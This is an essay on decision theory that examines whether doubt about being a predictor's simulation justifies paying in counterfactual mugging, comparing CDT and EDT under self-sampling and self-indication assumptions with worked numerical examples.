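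The defence also requires the simulation to care about the real person. Neal supposes that it has sympathy for the real you, or that you meant to give the money to charity anyway. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2011) explains why a simulation wouldn't automatically care. Two nationalists who believe "my country right or wrong" want different things if they live in different countries, and two identical selfish copies can likewise each want everything for themselves. A selfish simulation gains nothing from the reward, so an agent that would be selfish in either position values paying at 0.5 × (−$100) = −$50.

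CDT recommends paying only if your choice in the simulation also affects the predictor. In an example from a forum discussion, the predictor works out your answer without simulating you, but your penniless friend Bill simulates you hearing the request whenever the coin lands heads. You may be Bill's simulation, so you can't be sure the coin landed tails. But nothing you do in Bill's simulation affects the predictor, so CDT values paying at −$50. For EDT, doubt about the coin is enough, whoever creates it. EDT values paying at $4,950 because, if the coin landed heads, your paying is strong evidence that the predictor expected you to pay.

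### Counting the simulations

The same discussion contains a counterexample to careless versions of the argument. The predictor asks for $101 after tails and gives a payer only $100 after heads, and it runs two simulations after heads. The policy of paying is then worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $101 = −$0.50 before the toss, so someone who pays every time will gradually lose money. But two of the three possible listeners are simulations. If you therefore put your chance of being simulated at 2/3, paying seems to be worth

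2/3 × $100 − 1/3 × $101 = $33.

The sum counts the second simulation twice. Adding that simulation raises your chance of being simulated, and the sum also credits each simulation with the whole reward, although there is only one reward to earn. If you credit each simulation with half, the expected gain from paying is 2/3 × $50, or about $33.3, and the expected cost is 1/3 × $101, or about $33.7. Paying then loses about 33 cents on average, so you refuse. With *n* simulations, a reward *R* and a cost *C*, dividing the reward equally gives paying an expected value of (*R* − *C*)/(*n* + 1), which always has the same sign as the *ex ante* value, (*R* − *C*)/2.

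You could also correct the sum by changing the credence. If you give heads a probability of one half, however many simulations it produces, and attribute the whole $100 to your decision, you get −$0.50 again.

These corrections correspond to two standard theories of self-locating belief, which is belief about where or who you are. The usual test case is Sleeping Beauty, who wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, without remembering the first waking when she wakes again. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), as Armstrong defines it, you keep the ordinary probability of each possible world and then treat yourself as a random observer within it, so Beauty gives heads a probability of one half. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you treat yourself as a random member of all the observers you might be, so she gives heads one third.

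Armstrong observes that EDT with SSA generally reaches the same decisions as CDT with SIA. To see why the pairing matters, suppose that the predictor runs one simulation whichever way the coin lands. After tails, both the simulated and the real you then hear the request. SSA gives the simulation after heads a probability of one half and the two listeners after tails one quarter each, while SIA gives all three one third. CDT counts only the effects of your own act. EDT also takes your act as evidence of what the other listener does. For a request of $100, paying has these values:

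| Rule | Reward of $75 | Reward of $150 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy judged before the toss | −$12.50 | $25.00 |
| CDT with SIA | −$8.33 | $16.67 |
| EDT with SSA | −$12.50 | $25.00 |
| CDT with SSA | $12.50 | $50.00 |
| EDT with SIA | −$41.67 | −$16.67 |

CDT with SSA accepts a bad deal, and EDT with SIA rejects a good one. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* mentions that bookmakers can exploit both combinations with bets that guarantee them a loss. All four combinations pay in Nesov's case, where the reward is 100 times the cost, so the choice between them is easy to overlook.

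### What CDT can recover

Crediting each simulation with half the reward gives the right answer, but CDT doesn't let the agent choose how much credit to take, because the credit depends on how the predictor uses the simulations. If the predictor consults one of the two at random, each simulation's act matters half the time, so half the reward is the right credit. If it gives the reward only when both simulations pay, an agent that expects the other simulation to pay should credit itself with the full $100.

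Cooper and colleagues examine such cases in general, including for agents that can randomise. They call a policy ratifiable if an agent that expects to follow it finds no other act better. Their treatment of self-locating belief starts from Generalised Thirding, a form of SIA in which your credence in being at a given point is proportional to the number of copies of you that you expect to be there. They prove that, when a predictor's behaviour is a function of finitely many simulated choices, a policy is ratifiable for CDT exactly when the *ex ante* value has a zero or negative slope at that policy in the direction of every act. The best policy *ex ante* always meets this condition.

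In the simplest mugging, paying with probability *p* has an *ex ante* value of $4,950*p*. This value increases up to *p* = 1, so paying with certainty is the only ratifiable policy.

Bad policies can pass the test too. In the $101 case, if both simulations must pay, the *ex ante* value in dollars is

0.5 × 100*p*² − 0.5 × 101*p* = 50*p*² − 50.5*p*.

Refusing for certain is the best policy, and it is ratifiable. Paying for certain is also ratifiable, even though it loses 50 cents on average, because paying with slightly lower probability would lose more. The worst policy, paying with probability 0.505, is ratifiable too, because small changes in that probability barely change the average payoff. With Nesov's amounts, refusing is ratifiable because both simulations must pay to earn the reward, so an agent sure that the other will refuse can't earn it by paying.

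Cooper and colleagues find the same pattern in a complicated prisoner's dilemma between twins. In that game, CDT permits an agent to cooperate with a probability of about 0.88, which is the best policy, with a probability of about 0.36, which is the worst, or never. Their theorem therefore shows that CDT can permit the best policy, but an agent may need some other reason to choose it.

Their results also depend on two assumptions. The first is that each copy can randomise independently of the others. Suppose an agent may pay $1 to open one of two boxes, and the predictor has put $3 in the box that its simulation of the agent didn't open. If the agent and the simulation can't randomise separately, they always make the same choice, so any box the agent opens will be empty and it does best to open neither. But CDT favours opening a box, whatever the agent expects the simulation to do.

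The other assumption is that the predictor's behaviour never jumps as the agent's policy changes gradually. Cooper and colleagues prove that without this assumption, no reasonable theory of self-locating belief makes the best policy ratifiable in every case. A theory is reasonable here if an agent who follows it gives some credence to being any exact copy that may exist, takes their own act to make that copy's act more likely, and gives no credence to situations that can't arise.

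### Prediction without simulation

Many predictors don't simulate anyone. Cooper and colleagues handle them with Generalised Generalised Thirding, which applies whenever the predictor's behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's policy. The agent gives some credence to being any part of the world that depends on its policy, including a prediction. It weights each part by how often it expects that part to occur and how strongly that part responds to the policy. It also allows for the chance that, if it is the prediction, its act will come out differently.

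Take a predictor that is right 90% of the time and doesn't use simulations. One permissible weighting gives you a credence of one half in being the prediction made after heads. If you are the prediction, paying raises the chance of the reward from 0.1 to 0.9. Paying is therefore worth

0.5 × 0.8 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $3,950

more than refusing, which is exactly the difference between the two policies before the toss. The ratifiability test is also the same as before, so the approach recovers the best policy without assuming that anyone runs a simulation.

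Cooper and colleagues suggest that what an agent identifies with should perhaps depend only on how a thing behaves or functions. By that standard, you could identify with a perfect prediction of yourself, because it behaves as you do. They also require that self-locating beliefs not depend on the payoffs, so an agent can't adopt a belief just because it makes paying look profitable. Still, it is hard to believe that you might be a psychologist's written guess, because a written guess can't hear a request.

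They also let an agent give credence to being something whose observations differ from its own. Otherwise, twins in a prisoner's dilemma could each work out which one they were from a difference in shoe colour, and CDT would then stop recommending cooperation. Likewise, an agent in the mugging can have conclusive evidence of tails and still give weight to being a prediction made after heads. Someone who refuses to pay will see this as a way of ignoring the evidence, which an updateless agent does openly.

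### Objections to the simulation reading

Stastny calls the argument simple and elegant at first sight but "pretty hairy". He points out that it subtly violates the assumption that the predictor is honest, because if it simulates you after heads, it tells the simulation that the coin landed tails. If you trust everything you hear, you can't be that simulation, and paying is worth −$100 again. The predictor might still count as honest if it is telling the simulation about a simulated coin, which did land tails. But then you can't learn from the announcement how the real coin landed, so you lack the knowledge that Nesov's agent has.

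Another difficulty is that detailed simulations take a lot of computation, especially of something as large as a superintelligence. A predictor may use a coarser simulation, but that may choose differently from the original. It may also be detectable from the inside. If you can carry out a calculation that would be too demanding for the simulation, you can infer that you are real, and doubt about being simulated then gives you no reason to pay.

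Neal's discussion of errors helps separate harmless errors from damaging ones. If the predictor runs an accurate simulation but a careless assistant sometimes misreports the result, the argument still holds, because you still can't tell whether you are the simulation. If the simulation goes wrong whenever a person thinks of one particular argument, it no longer tracks what that person will do.

The predictor could also simulate someone with different goals. In Stastny's example, you want paperclips and the simulated version of you wants staplers. The predictor still learns how your way of reasoning responds to the request, but neither version cares about benefiting the other. Stastny thinks this mainly affects CDT agents, but in the mugging it can affect EDT agents too. If you know that the simulation wants staplers and you want paperclips, you know you are the real person after tails, and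 refusing is rational under both theories.

Stastny is unsure how far the argument extends to a mugging that depends on a digit of pi. Nobody can simulate an agent in an impossible world, but a predictor could simulate you in a possible one and tell you falsely that the digit was odd. If you haven't calculated the digit, you might be in such a simulation. If you have calculated it and got an odd number, the predictor would also have had to tamper with your arithmetic.

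### A reason to pay in a different case

Doubt about being simulated gives updateful agents a good reason to pay, so it can't also be a reason to become updateless. It is a reason to pay because an agent who might be simulated doesn't know that the coin landed tails. If you received proof that you were real, your credence in being the simulation would fall to zero and you would lose that reason, but an updateless agent would still hand over the $100 knowing that the coin had landed tails.

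Neal might reply that such proof is impossible, because accurate prediction needs simulation. The philosopher Robert Nozick, who first discussed Newcomb's problem in print, ruled out explanations such as time travel, and Neal thinks that anyone who presents the case as a paradox should at least hint at another method. That demand is reasonable if the predictor is nearly perfect, but in the mugging any accuracy above 50.5% makes paying the better policy. If a psychologist predicts correctly 60% of the time without simulating anyone, paying is better by $10,000 × 0.6 − $5,050 = $950 on average. The simulation argument doesn't apply to such cases, and they raise the original question just as well.

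The argument applies to an agent born into the problem. If the coin landing heads would have led the predictor to simulate this agent before creating it, the agent can wonder from its first moment whether it is the simulation. If it thinks it is equally likely to be simulated or real, paying has an expected value of $4,950. Stastny says this defence, unlike his other motivations for paying, can apply to such agents even if they follow orthodox CDT. Two agents with the same present beliefs about how the predictor works should have the same doubt, whatever their pasts, so the defence doesn't rely on a norm that holds across time.

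Armstrong reaches the same verdict without using self-locating probabilities. He assumes that an agent can commit itself to a later decision, and that how a decision problem arose doesn't affect what one should do in it. An agent with a past would commit itself to paying, so the newborn agent should pay too. To support the second assumption, he imagines that Sleeping Beauty has forgotten her life before the experiment, and argues that she shouldn't pay to have those memories back while she decides. But his argument starts from a commitment made in advance, so it relies on consistency over time, unlike the appeal to doubt about being simulated.

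The defence usually fails if the predictor used a ten-year-old record. If the predictor only reads the record, it runs no simulation, so the agent can't be a simulation. If it simulates the agent's former self, the simulation reasons in the old way, and an agent that notices it now thinks differently can tell that it is not the simulation. Under Generalised Generalised Thirding, the agent should also refuse, because the prediction doesn't depend on its present policy and paying is therefore worth −$100. But an agent that has forgotten how it used to think may reasonably assign a probability above 1/101 to being the simulated former self. It will then pay, even if it is in fact the real agent and gains nothing by paying.
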